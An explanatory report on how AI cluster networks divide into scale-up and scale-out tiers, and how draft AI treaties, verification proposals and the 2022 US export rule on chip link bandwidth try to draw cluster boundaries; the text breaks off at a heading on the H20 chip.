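# Where scale-up ends and scale-out begins in AI networks, and whether a treaty can define the boundary

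## Two kinds of network inside an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of accelerators and the networks that let them work on one job. Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most large clusters have two networks. The scale-up network is the faster one, and joins a small group of chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. The scale-out network connects these groups. It reaches far more chips, but each chip can send much less data over it.

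Engineers drew this distinction for their own purposes, but some proposals for limiting the training of powerful AI systems by treaty now depend on it too. These proposals would limit tightly linked groups of chips or the links between groups, so they need a way to tell where a group ends. How well the engineers' distinction can serve that purpose depends on what each network is for. Clusters have two kinds of network because of how training work is divided.

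### Why training needs many chips

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a series of layers. The numbers each layer passes to the next are called activations. The training software compares the output with the text that came next, then works back through the layers to calculate a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and size of the needed change.

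A single chip has neither the memory nor the speed to train a large model. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) work through both limits in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of training. A model of 100 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes (GB) before training starts, and training commonly needs four to ten times as much because the chips must also hold gradients, activations and the working values of the update rule. A model of 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, would need more than three years to train on a trillion tokens with a single chip.

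For a large model, the two limits give very different chip counts. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of eleven families of scale-up network, estimates both counts for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Holding the parameters and their training data takes at least 102 Nvidia H100 chips. Finishing the training in 60 days takes about 18,500 if the chips reach 40% of their peak speed; Meta reported using more than 16,000. So roughly a hundred chips must work closely together to hold one copy of the model, and well over a hundred copies must work together more loosely to finish in time. Open models have since reached 2.8 trillion parameters.

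### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. The copies combine their gradients before every update so that they stay identical. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. One group of chips runs the first few layers and sends its activations to the group that runs the next few, and gradients later travel back the other way. Tensor parallelism splits the layers themselves, so several chips share a single matrix multiplication and must combine their partial results before the layer can continue.

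Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. A layer in these models contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to be sent to its experts and back.

Avesani and colleagues calculated how much traffic each method generates for one small model, with 128 million parameters in 12 layers, spread over eight chips. The activations for one mini-batch of text come to about 50 megabytes (MB).

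| Method | What the chips exchange | Amount in the example | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for the whole model | 256 MB | Once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations forward, gradients back | 50 MB each way | Once per mini-batch at each cut |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | Four exchanges of 50 MB | In every layer, for every mini-batch |
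| Expert parallelism | Tokens on their way to experts and back | 175 MB sent by each chip | In every layer with experts, for every mini-batch |

Over twelve layers, the tensor exchanges add up to about 2.4 GB for a single mini-batch, about nine times what data parallelism needs for a whole update. In this example, the forward pass takes about 3 milliseconds per layer, so the chips must finish an exchange every 1.5 milliseconds or stand idle. The figure for expert traffic assumes that each token visits one expert and that the load is even. According to *HybridEP* (2025), a paper on training across data centres, expert traffic grows in proportion to the number of experts that each token activates. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, sends each token to eight experts. *HybridEP* describes data and pipeline parallelism as "bandwidth-friendly". The network paper *Photonic Rails in ML Datacenters* (2025)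 notes that the methods differ in timing and pattern as well as volume, and *RailX* (2025), another network design, treats tensor parallelism as usually the heaviest source of traffic.

How fast must the links be, then? Xu and colleagues approximate the time for one exchange as

time ≈ r × α + D ÷ B

where r is the number of rounds that have to follow one another, α the fixed delay of each round, D the data each chip must send, and B the bandwidth it has. For large exchanges the second term decides. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for 8,192 tokens take up 268 MB. A common way of adding them up across eight chips passes pieces round a ring, first to form the sums and then to hand them out, and makes each chip send 1.75 times that amount, or 470 MB. Doing this in 2 milliseconds takes 235 GB per second (GB/s) from each chip, and doing it in 1 millisecond takes 470 GB/s. The same survey puts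 expert parallelism in DeepSeek-V3 at 117 to 235 GB/s.

The time budgets behind these numbers are the survey's own assumptions, and the results are meant only as orders of magnitude. A slower network would still work, but the exchanges would take longer. At 100 GB/s, sending the 470 MB would take 4.7 milliseconds. With two such exchanges in each of 126 layers, a forward pass would spend about 1.2 seconds on them, compared with a quarter of a second at 470 GB/s.

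The first term of the formula matters more when a finished model is answering users. The model produces one token at a time and each exchange carries only about 33 kilobytes, so fixed delays take up most of the exchange time. Xu and colleagues arrive at a budget of 4 to 10 microseconds (µs) per exchange for a fast service.

Avesani and colleagues describe the resulting practice, in which tensor parallelism generally stays inside a server or another group with very fast links, while pipeline and data parallelism run between servers. Nvidia, which sells the fast links, makes the same argument for expert parallelism. DeepSeek departed from this practice when it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Its expert groups of 64 chips each spanned eight servers, so some of the most demanding traffic in the run crossed the slower network. Any rule that relies on slow links to hold back a training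 run has to account for engineers' willingness to rearrange the work.

### The two networks and their vocabulary

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the field's vocabulary is still loose. Here a scale-up domain means the set of accelerators that can reach one another over the scale-up network. The survey's stricter definition also requires them to share one scheme of addressing, routing and management. The survey expressly allows a domain to cover several racks.

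Inside most domains, the chips connect through switches, devices that take in data on one port and send it out on another. A layer of switches is called a tier. In a single-tier network, data crosses one switch between any two chips, and designers add bandwidth by running several switches side by side. Because each switch links to every chip, the number of ports on a switch limits the number of chips. To go beyond that limit, designers add a second tier, and data between distant chips passes through a lower switch, an upper switch and another lower switch.

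The second tier adds delay. Sharada Yeluri, an engineer at the network company Juniper, estimated in a 2025 article for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, that data takes roughly half a microsecond to travel between chips through a single purpose-built switch. Most of that time is spent in the circuits at the ends of the cables, not in the switch itself. By the same component figures, two more switches and two more cables would about double the delay.

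A second tier also requires more hardware. In the tutorial *Scaling Fabric Technologies for AI Clusters*, Vallis (2025), an architect at the chip designer AMD, calculated that adding one at full bandwidth to a domain of 144 chips would triple the number of switches and add 10,368 connections. Lower-bandwidth links between the tiers would reduce the extra hardware but slow the chips down. Distance is another constraint, because copper cable loses signal quickly at these speeds. Xu and colleagues note that plain copper cannot reach across racks at 200 gigabits per second per lane. Optical fibre can, but Vallis calculated that a domain of 288 chips would need 4,608 ordinary plug-in optical modules, which would cost about $18 million, and that one would fail roughly every nine days. Domains have tended to end at the edge of a rack for these reasons, but better switches or cheaper optics would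 weaken all of these constraints.

The two networks also differ in how a chip accesses another chip's data. With memory access, also called load/store, a chip reads or writes another chip's memory with the same kind of instruction it uses for its own, so the memory of the whole domain looks like one pool. With message passing, a network adapter moves data between chips in explicit transfers. In AI clusters this usually means remote direct memory access (RDMA), where the adapter copies data straight from one machine's memory to another's without the main processor handling each copy. RDMA counts as message passing despite its name, because software first has to set up a connection and register the memory involved. Yeluri puts the delay in such cases in the tens of microseconds.

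How much the difference matters for AI is debatable. Yeluri points out that most transfers between chips run from a few kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes, far more than the 256 bytes of a typical load or store, so RDMA with connections set up in advance might do nearly as well. The main counterargument is that sending data in small pieces lets the receiving chip start work before the whole transfer has arrived. The "put" and "get" operations that Xu and colleagues describe are a middle ground. A program on the chip names an address in another chip's memory, and an engine moves the block in the background. Some software offers such operations over both networks and picks the path itself, so the programmer may hardly notice the edge of a domain, although the data still moves more slowly beyond it.

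### Typical figures, and how to count bandwidth

*Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026), a set of slides from the switch maker Broadcom, gives upper limits for the size and delay of each network. The slides do not give bandwidth per chip, so the bandwidth figures in the table come from Xu and colleagues and, for one current product, from Nvidia.

| | Scale-up network | Scale-out network |
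|---|---|---|
| Chips reached | Fewer than 2,000 | Fewer than 512,000 |
| Round-trip delay | Under 5 µs | Under 15 µs |
| Way of exchanging data | Memory access | Message passing |
| Switch tiers | Usually one | Several |
| One-way bandwidth per chip | Hundreds of GB/s; 1,800 in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack | About 100 GB/s per adapter port, which several chips may share |

These are a vendor's round numbers for a whole class of equipment, and particular systems will fall well within them. Vaidya's maximum delays for the two kinds of network differ by a factor of only three. The gap in bandwidth is larger, and its size depends on how one counts bandwidth.

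Per-chip bandwidth here always means the data one chip can send per second, in GB/s and in one direction. Manufacturers' figures often need converting to this measure. Makers of network adapters quote bits per second, and there are eight bits in a byte, so an adapter port of 800 gigabits per second carries 100 GB/s. Makers of scale-up links usually quote bytes, but often add together what a chip can send and receive at the same time. Nvidia's per-chip figure for the Vera Rubin rack is 3.6 terabytes per second "bidirectional", which is 1,800 GB/s each way. Comparing 3,600 with the adapter's 100 would overstate the ratio by a factor of two.

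The bandwidth step is the per-chip bandwidth inside a domain divided by the per-chip bandwidth leaving it. A chip with 1,800 GB/s inside the domain and one 100 GB/s adapter port to the outside has a step of 18, and a second port would reduce it to 9. This calculation uses rated speeds, but congestion and shared adapters can make the real step larger, particularly because the scale-out network has more places where traffic can queue.

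A third kind of network, which the industry calls scale-across, links buildings, campuses or regions. Vaidya's slides list distances of 1 to 100 kilometres, delays in milliseconds and a reach of more than a million chips. Operators want these links because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. But joining two large clusters this way does not make them behave like one tightly integrated system, as Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) explains.

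### What changes at the edge of a domain

Until recently an engineer could find the edge of a scale-up domain without much thought, because five features changed there together.

The protocol changed at the edge of the scale-up domain, from a link such as Nvidia's NVLink or AMD's Infinity Fabric inside to InfiniBand or Ethernet outside. Chips communicated through memory access within the domain and message passing beyond it. The members of a domain shared a server or a rack, and everything else was in a different box. The installed cables and switches determined which chips belonged to each domain, so moving a chip to another domain meant rewiring. Per-chip bandwidth was also lower outside the domain, often by a factor of ten or so.

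The five features coincide because of cost and product design. For example, the short reach of copper ties high bandwidth to a single enclosure, and a vendor that builds its own chips and switches has little reason to use a common protocol between them. Different engineering choices can separate the features, and each network family in the later sections separates at least one from the rest. A rule based on the protocol will then put the boundary in a different place from a rule based on bandwidth or the rack enclosure.

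This is a practical problem for anyone writing a rule. Limiting the size of a linked group requires counting its members, and limiting the links between groups requires knowing which links lead out of a group. The owner must be able to tell before construction whether a cluster will comply. Two inspectors looking at the same building should reach the same answer, and the owner should not be able to change it by relabelling the equipment.

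Suppose two racks hold 64 chips each, and every chip can send 800 GB/s within its own rack, 400 GB/s to the other rack and nothing anywhere else. A group's outward bandwidth is the total one-way capacity of the links leaving it, divided by its number of chips. If the boundary is drawn around each rack, there are two groups of 64 chips, each with an outward bandwidth of 400 GB/s. If it is drawn around both racks together, there is one group of 128 chips with an outward bandwidth of zero. The hardware is the same either way, but a strict cap on outward bandwidth would forbid the first grouping and allow the second, while a cap of 100 chips per group would allow the first and forbid the second.

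The engineering literature defines a scale-up network by what a user needs from it, which does not settle where the boundary lies. Xu and colleagues count a network as scale-up for a given workload, divided in a given way, if it connects enough chips with enough bandwidth and a short enough delay. They reject any fixed number of chips, link speed or technology as the test. They estimate that serving Llama 3.1 405B takes 16 chips, 235 to 470 GB/s per chip and exchanges of 4 to 10 µs. This test is sensible for a designer choosing equipment, but an inspector could apply it only after learning which model the owner meant to run and how the software would divide the work.

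## Where draft treaties and verification proposals draw the line

An inspector who does not know the owner's model cannot apply Xu and colleagues' test for a scale-up network, so people who draft limits on AI training have written their own tests. These tests concern tightly linked groups of chips, but the published texts mostly draw the boundary somewhere other than where engineers divide scale-up from scale-out.

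Some drafters want inspectors to find an existing boundary, so they can decide which chips count as one cluster that the owner must register. Others want to impose a boundary by requiring the owner to divide a cluster into groups of a chosen size and slow down all traffic between them. Finding a boundary works only if the hardware has a recognisable one. Imposing one requires less of the hardware because the drafters choose where it goes, but inspectors then have to make sure that no data gets around it.

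### The Fixed Set

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed imposing a boundary, which they called the Fixed Set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea. In this version, chips come assembled in pods, with fast links inside each pod and deliberately limited links outside it. Each chip is permitted to connect only to the others in its pod. A secure hardware component certifies the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip. The owner could still run smaller jobs, but would struggle to combine many pods for a large training run.

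This design does not depend on a scale-up network. O'Gara and colleagues do not specify the pod size, which could be one server or thirty. They list the right pod size and the right limit on outside bandwidth as open research questions, and note that the answers depend on how training methods develop.

They also describe a looser version without predefined pods. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, check the identity of any chip it exchanged data with, and refuse to communicate with more than a permitted number. A regulator could raise or lower that number depending on what the owner was permitted to do. But this cap would not by itself limit the size of the group. In a ring exchange, each chip communicates with only two others, so a thousand chips could combine their gradients under a cap of two partners each. To prevent this, the regulator would have to ensure that no chip's partners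 had partners outside the group, which would recreate the pods.

Either version requires some part of the cluster to do the counting. Management software already shows operators their clusters in detail, but the owner might be able to tamper with it easily. Network adapters and switches have information only about the devices attached directly to them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and issuing keys only to permitted groups. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a chip and the rest of its server, but the NVLink ports would probably need similar circuits.

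A limit on one network can also be evaded through the others. An owner whose NVLink connections were restricted could pass data over PCIe to the server's main processor and on to other chips, though more slowly. A few compromised devices could smuggle averaged gradients between pods, so the owner would not have to break the protection on every chip. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so a pod with a fixed membership needs a secure way to admit replacements.

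Other policy papers have taken up the approach. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and restricted bandwidth among the conditions that the US government could attach to chip exports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) restates the idea as a cap on either the bandwidth between chips or the number of GPUs that can communicate during a training run. It expects some benefit in the near term, but less and less as developers learn to train with little communication. Such training methods, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging a compressed set of changes, are the main threat to every bandwidth limit discussed here.

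### A pod of 128 chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already worked out illustrative numbers for a similar scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their scheme would leave existing chips as they are and put a special network device at the edge of each pod, with a physical switch between a fast setting and a very slow one. Inspectors could check the switch in person or by camera without learning anything about the owner's model or data. On the slow setting, a pod could still answer users, because only text has to go in and out, but joint training would be impractical because pods that train together have to exchange gradients.

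Their example is Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100s. With 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, a pod must send about 810 GB of gradients for every update, and receive as much. Between updates, each pod processes 16 stretches of text of 8,192 tokens, or 131,072 tokens in all. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token and parameter, and Scher and Thiergart assume that each chip manages 400 trillion operations per second. The time per update is then

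131,072 × 6 × 405 billion ÷ (128 × 400 trillion) ≈ 6.2 seconds

and 810 GB every 6.2 seconds comes to about 131 GB/s in each direction.

The estimate for inference (running a finished model) starts from Meta's report that 16 chips can read in about 5,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would read 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token, and the pod needs 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s). By this estimate, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

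Scher and Thiergart then allow for an owner who tries to train with less communication. They assume the owner could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which would reduce the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). Their suggested limit is 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB/s, each way. That is enough for the inference traffic and would slow even the reduced-communication training run about a hundredfold. They describe the adjustment as rough. One of the two reductions comes from experiments on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and multiplying the two assumes that they combine perfectly.

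They also checked pipeline parallelism, since activations are much smaller than gradients. Suppose an owner claimed to be serving users with 128 pods but was really using each pod as one stage of a single huge model. If each token's activations were 5,000 numbers, the limit would let through 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama 3.1 405B's training.

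At 125 KB/s, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A window long enough to load a model is also long enough to exchange a full set of parameter changes, so the equipment would have to keep outgoing traffic slow while incoming traffic is fast. Scher and Thiergart propose separate limits for each direction but leave the design of the loading window to later work.

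This pod of 128 H100s is sixteen servers on a scale-out network, not a scale-up domain, because H100s normally come eight to a server and NVLink joins only those eight. Scher and Thiergart ask for links of more than 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or 50 GB/s, inside the pod, which is within the range of ordinary network adapters. They based the pod's size on how Meta's software divided the work of training Llama 3.1 405B, which used 128 chips for each copy of the model during most of the run.

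The limit is also far below any speed that separates scale-up from scale-out, since it is 400,000 times slower than a 400 Gbit/s link. A rule that only banned scale-up links between pods would hardly affect data parallelism, which normally runs over the scale-out network. To stop pods from training together, the rule also has to throttle the scale-out network, to a limit that Scher and Thiergart expect to be stricter than the one plain Ethernet cabling would impose.

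### Which chips count as one cluster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, wrote a draft treaty that was published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article II defines a "covered chip cluster", which governments would have to declare and open to continuous inspection. A cluster is covered if its computing capacity exceeds that of 16 H100 chips.

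Chips count as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between "distinct hosts/chassis" exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them "to perform workloads together". The examples include Nvidia's 72-chip, rack-scale GB200 NVL72, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers would be exempt because together they have exactly 16 chips.

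MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters wanted the 25 Gbit/s figure (about 3 GB/s) to be below the speed of AI hardware links but above almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. One 800 Gbit/s adapter port is 32 times faster. The clause therefore separates data-centre networks of every kind from the ordinary internet, and it puts scale-up and scale-out networks on the same side.

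The words "host" and "chassis" are clear for an eight-chip server. A host is normally a computer with its own main processor and operating system, and a chassis is the box around it, so the server is both. The words are ambiguous for a rack-scale machine, which has many trays, each with a few AI chips, its own main processors and its own enclosure. Switches in the same rack join the chips of all the trays into one scale-up domain. The NVLink traffic between trays counts towards the 25 Gbit/s if each tray is a host, but is internal and does not count if the whole rack is one chassis. *Article II* calls the GB200 NVL72 a "server", which favours treating the rack as one chassis, but the word appears only in a list of examples.

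The ambiguity is harmless for registration. A rack of 72 such chips exceeds the threshold, and the chips are in one place, so the rack is covered under either reading of the bandwidth condition. The ambiguity would matter if someone reused the phrase in a rule that limited traffic between hosts, because the rule would restrict NVLink inside the rack on one reading but not on the other.

The bandwidth condition has other gaps. It adds up the bandwidth between all hosts, so enough slow connections would together exceed 25 Gbit/s even if no single link came close. The text does not specify whether to count one direction or both, or whether to count rated capacity or actual traffic. It also sets no distance for "physically co-located", so it is unclear whether neighbouring buildings on one campus qualify. The last condition covers many of these cases, but it depends on what the owner does with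 the chips, and an inspector who finds one small group may have no evidence of the others.

MIRI addressed that weakness in April 2026. An owner could hide thousands of small groups of chips, each below the threshold, and train one model across them over the internet. The original clause already prohibited this, but if inspectors found one group, the owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. After simulating such networks, MIRI added a limit on accelerator memory. A cluster is now covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and requires five times as many groups.

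Memory matters because each group in such a network usually holds a full copy of the model. A total of 1,280 GB is enough to train a model of roughly 64 to 160 billion parameters at two bytes each, according to Avesani and colleagues' rule of thumb. Unlike a bandwidth test, the memory limit does not depend on how the chips are connected. Inspectors can add up the memory on the chips they find, but they still have to decide which chips belong to the group.

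*Article VII* of the same draft treaty would also let its inspection agency impose a boundary by restricting bandwidth and delay "between different chips, or between chips and their datacenter network", to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. This wording is close to the engineers' distinction, since the first phrase would include scale-up links and the second describes the scale-out network. But the article sets no numerical limits on bandwidth or delay and no maximum group size, and the agency could apply either restriction without deciding where one network ends and the other begins.

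### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether the gap between training and inference traffic exists on real hardware. Aaron Scher, who co-authored the 128-chip calculation, supervised the project, so it was not an independent check. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. Within each server, the chips communicated over PCIe rather than NVLink, at 32 GB/s one way. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put this at roughly a twentieth of the speed of NVLink in a standard A100 server, but the 600 GB/s they cite for NVLink adds both directions. Counted one way, NVLink is about nine times as fast as their PCIe links.

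They trained two small language models across the servers and ran text, image and video models for comparison.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Training with an exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s on average |

An alarm set at 1 MB/s separated the training runs from the inference runs in every case. Loading a model also set it off, so a working system would need an exception for loading. Image generation came close to the threshold, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting it to the kind of work a cluster does.

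They acknowledge several weaknesses in the setup. The monitoring software ran on the machines under inspection, so the owner could easily have falsified its reports. It took a reading only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts of traffic, so a second alarm was set for more than 2 GB in an hour. The models were small enough to fit on one or two chips. Training inside a single server would go undetected, and reinforcement learning might too, because most of its work is running the model to produce answers for it to learn from.

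The threshold would also need to change for larger machines. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving users would need about 1.4 MB/s. That exceeds their own alarm threshold and is 11 times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggested for a pod with more chips. Newer chips and better software process more tokens per second, so legitimate traffic increases even if the number of chips stays the same.

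The experiment supports the case for imposing a boundary. Traffic across the chosen edge differed by a factor of at least 100,000 between ordinary training and text generation, although the hardware had no scale-up network and the edge was just the wall of a server. The experiment could not test whether an inspector could find the edge of a scale-up domain.

### Racks as pods

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification methods, proposes limiting bandwidth on the cables leaving each rack to 100 KB/s. These cables are easy to reach, which makes them more practical to limit than the dense copper scale-up connections that join the chips inside the rack. The 100 KB/s figure is based on an estimate that Google's text traffic amounts to about 20 KB/s of input for every 100 H100-equivalents.

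*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, makes the same choice more explicitly. It uses one GB200 NVL72 rack as its example pod, so its imposed boundary coincides with a scale-up domain. A device on the rack's outside connection would limit traffic to 1 Gbit/s each way, averaged over a minute. A router would also send each user request to a randomly chosen pod, to make it hard for pods to pass data to one another. Lucid chose the rack because it can serve a model of about 6 trillion parameters efficiently, and a different model could lead to a different pod size. Lucid has not yet built the system or tested it against attacks.

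The 125 MB/s cap is much looser than the earlier ones. Lucid calculates that a rack at full speed could read about 450,000 tokens per second, which takes 5 to 6 MB/s with a generous allowance for packaging the data, and that image-heavy requests could take 30 to 60 MB/s. The cap allows about twice the highest of these rates. An AI research tool produced these estimates, and nobody has checked them against a working rack.

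| Proposal | Group | Cap on traffic leaving the group | Cap per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s in sixteen servers | 125 KB/s | About 1 KB/s |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | Rack of about 100 H100-equivalents | 100 KB/s | About 1 KB/s per H100-equivalent |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Server with two A100s | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | Rack with 72 chips | 125 MB/s | About 1.7 MB/s |

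The caps differ by a factor of more than a thousand, both in total and per chip, mainly because the proposals assume different amounts of legitimate traffic. Chip counts are also a poor guide to how much training a pod can do. On Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, 128 H100s would need about 23 years to do the arithmetic for training Llama 3.1 405B. Lucid's single rack of 72 newer chips would need about four years at Lucid's assumed training speed, partly because Lucid assumes less precise arithmetic.

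Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that limits bandwidth below the level of the rack, at each tray, using data processing units (programmable network processors). They take its success as further evidence that such limits can work. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a different instrument, which computes a short fingerprint of everything that crosses a link so that a verifier can check the traffic later. This is harder than limiting bandwidth because the instrument has to keep up with links of 400 Gbit/s or more. On the unit Amodo tested, the built-in encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 Gbit/s.

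A data processing unit handles the tray's Ethernet or InfiniBand traffic but not its NVLink traffic. In a rack where NVLink joins the trays, putting such limiters in every tray would still leave all the chips connected at full speed, so the smallest group they could isolate would be the whole scale-up domain.

No published proposal appears to cap the size of a scale-up domain specifically. The closest is O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap on interconnected chips, which applies to any link and sets no number. Domain size still affects every scheme that depends on limiters outside the rack, because it determines the smallest pod that inspectors can enforce without modifying the machine. If a manufacturer sold a domain of several hundred chips, a treaty that limited pods to 128 chips would have to ban the product, require its maker to divide it, or allow a larger pod.

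## The United States' 600-gigabyte-per-second chip rule

No treaty limits the links between AI chips, but United States export rules did from October 2022 to November 2023. The speed of a chip's links helped determine whether companies could sell it to China. The limit applied to each chip separately, so officials did not have to decide where a group of chips ends.

### What the rule counted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the rule on 7 October 2022. It wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the US list of controlled goods. Anyone shipping a 3A090 chip to China, or a computer containing one, needed a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse.

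A chip fell under 3A090 only if it reached both a computing threshold and a link threshold. The computing threshold was 4,800, which the exporter compared with the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reaches exactly 4,800.

To meet the link criterion, the chip needed an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of at least 600 GB/s. Both directions counted, so a chip with equal speeds each way reached the threshold at 300 GB/s in each direction. The entry was not limited to any protocol, so the total included NVLink ports, PCIe connections and any network ports on the chip.

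The only exception was traffic to and from volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents without power. AI chips exchange data with their own memory at thousands of gigabytes per second, so including that traffic would have put nearly all of them over the limit.

The A100, then Nvidia's leading product, has a total transfer rate of 664 GB/s, about a tenth over the threshold. Its NVLink ports carry 600 GB/s with both directions added, which alone reaches the threshold, and its PCIe connection adds 32 GB/s each way.

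The Bureau also tried to keep the test simple and hard to evade. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so nobody needed to measure a chip in operation. The entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed speed, so a maker could not avoid the rule by slowing the links with software that a customer might later undo. A separate entry, 3A991.p, set a much lower link threshold of 150 GB/s, which applied regardless of a chip's computing performance, but it required licences only for a few destinations, such as Iran, Syria and North Korea.

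### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could make a chip legal again by reducing either figure. Nvidia reduced the link speed, as Gregory Allen describes in *DeepSeek* (2025), his written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Allen directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and drew partly on interviews with officials.

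Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100 chips, which lowered their link speed below the threshold but left their processing power unchanged. It sold these modified chips in China as the A800. Software cannot restore a blown fuse, so the rule's wording about programmable chips did not cover the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, the A100's successor.

US officials had not expected this. According to Allen, they knew the rule would block the A100 and H100, and assumed Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They also assumed Nvidia would need several years to develop a chip that exceeded only one of the two thresholds.

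Slower links cost less performance than their speed alone suggests, because chips spend only part of their time waiting for them. If f is the share of a training run spent waiting for exchanges, and each exchange now takes k times as long, the new running time is roughly

1 − f + f × k

times the old one. Suppose that chips wait for a fifth of the time and their links run at half speed. The run then takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 times as long. Engineers can reduce the loss further by scheduling calculations to overlap with the exchanges, or by sending less data.

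In May 2023, industry experts cited by Reuters forecast that the H800 would take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks, and could possibly double some costs (The Japan Times, 2023). For Chinese buyers, the more relevant comparison was with the equipment they already had. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, expected H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023).

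The threshold was also fairly generous for running a large model. Xu and colleagues estimated that tensor parallelism in Llama 3.1 405B requires 235 to 470 GB/s one way per chip. A chip just below the legal limit had almost 300 GB/s one way across all its links, which is within that range.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known result of training on the reduced chips. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 H800 hours for the final run, or about 57 days on its 2,048 chips. That total leaves out earlier experiments, and a percentage slowdown would not capture the effort of designing around the slower links. The hardware is also in some doubt, since DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any use of banned H100s. Allen nevertheless accepts that a model as good as V3 can be trained on H800s alone, citing the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of DeepSeek's design choices make most sense for chips with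 limited link bandwidth.

### Why the Bureau dropped the link threshold

Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that A800 and H800 sales were undermining the policy. The government did not issue new rules until October 2023. No precise sales figures exist for the two chips, but Nvidia's total disclosed sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion.

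In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it removed "interconnect bandwidth" from the test because of public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which has the same title as the 2022 rule, gives more detail on the national security analysis. The Bureau had learned that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, so slowing the links had not made the chips different enough.

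A commenter had asked the Bureau to define the transfer rate and explain how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs. In the same document, the Bureau replied that it was keeping the parameter. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the new thresholds contain no transfer rate and the press release confirms its removal.

The 2023 version of 3A090 measures chips by total processing performance, a simplified form of the old computing score, and performance density, which is roughly total processing performance divided by chip area. The strictest tier covers chips that score at least 4,800, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers some weaker or less dense chips, which exporters could ship to China if they notified the Bureau and it did not object. Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centres.

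The Bureau added the density measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Without it, a manufacturer could have divided a design that scores 4,800 into three chips that score 1,600 each and sold them all freely.

### How the H20 kept its links

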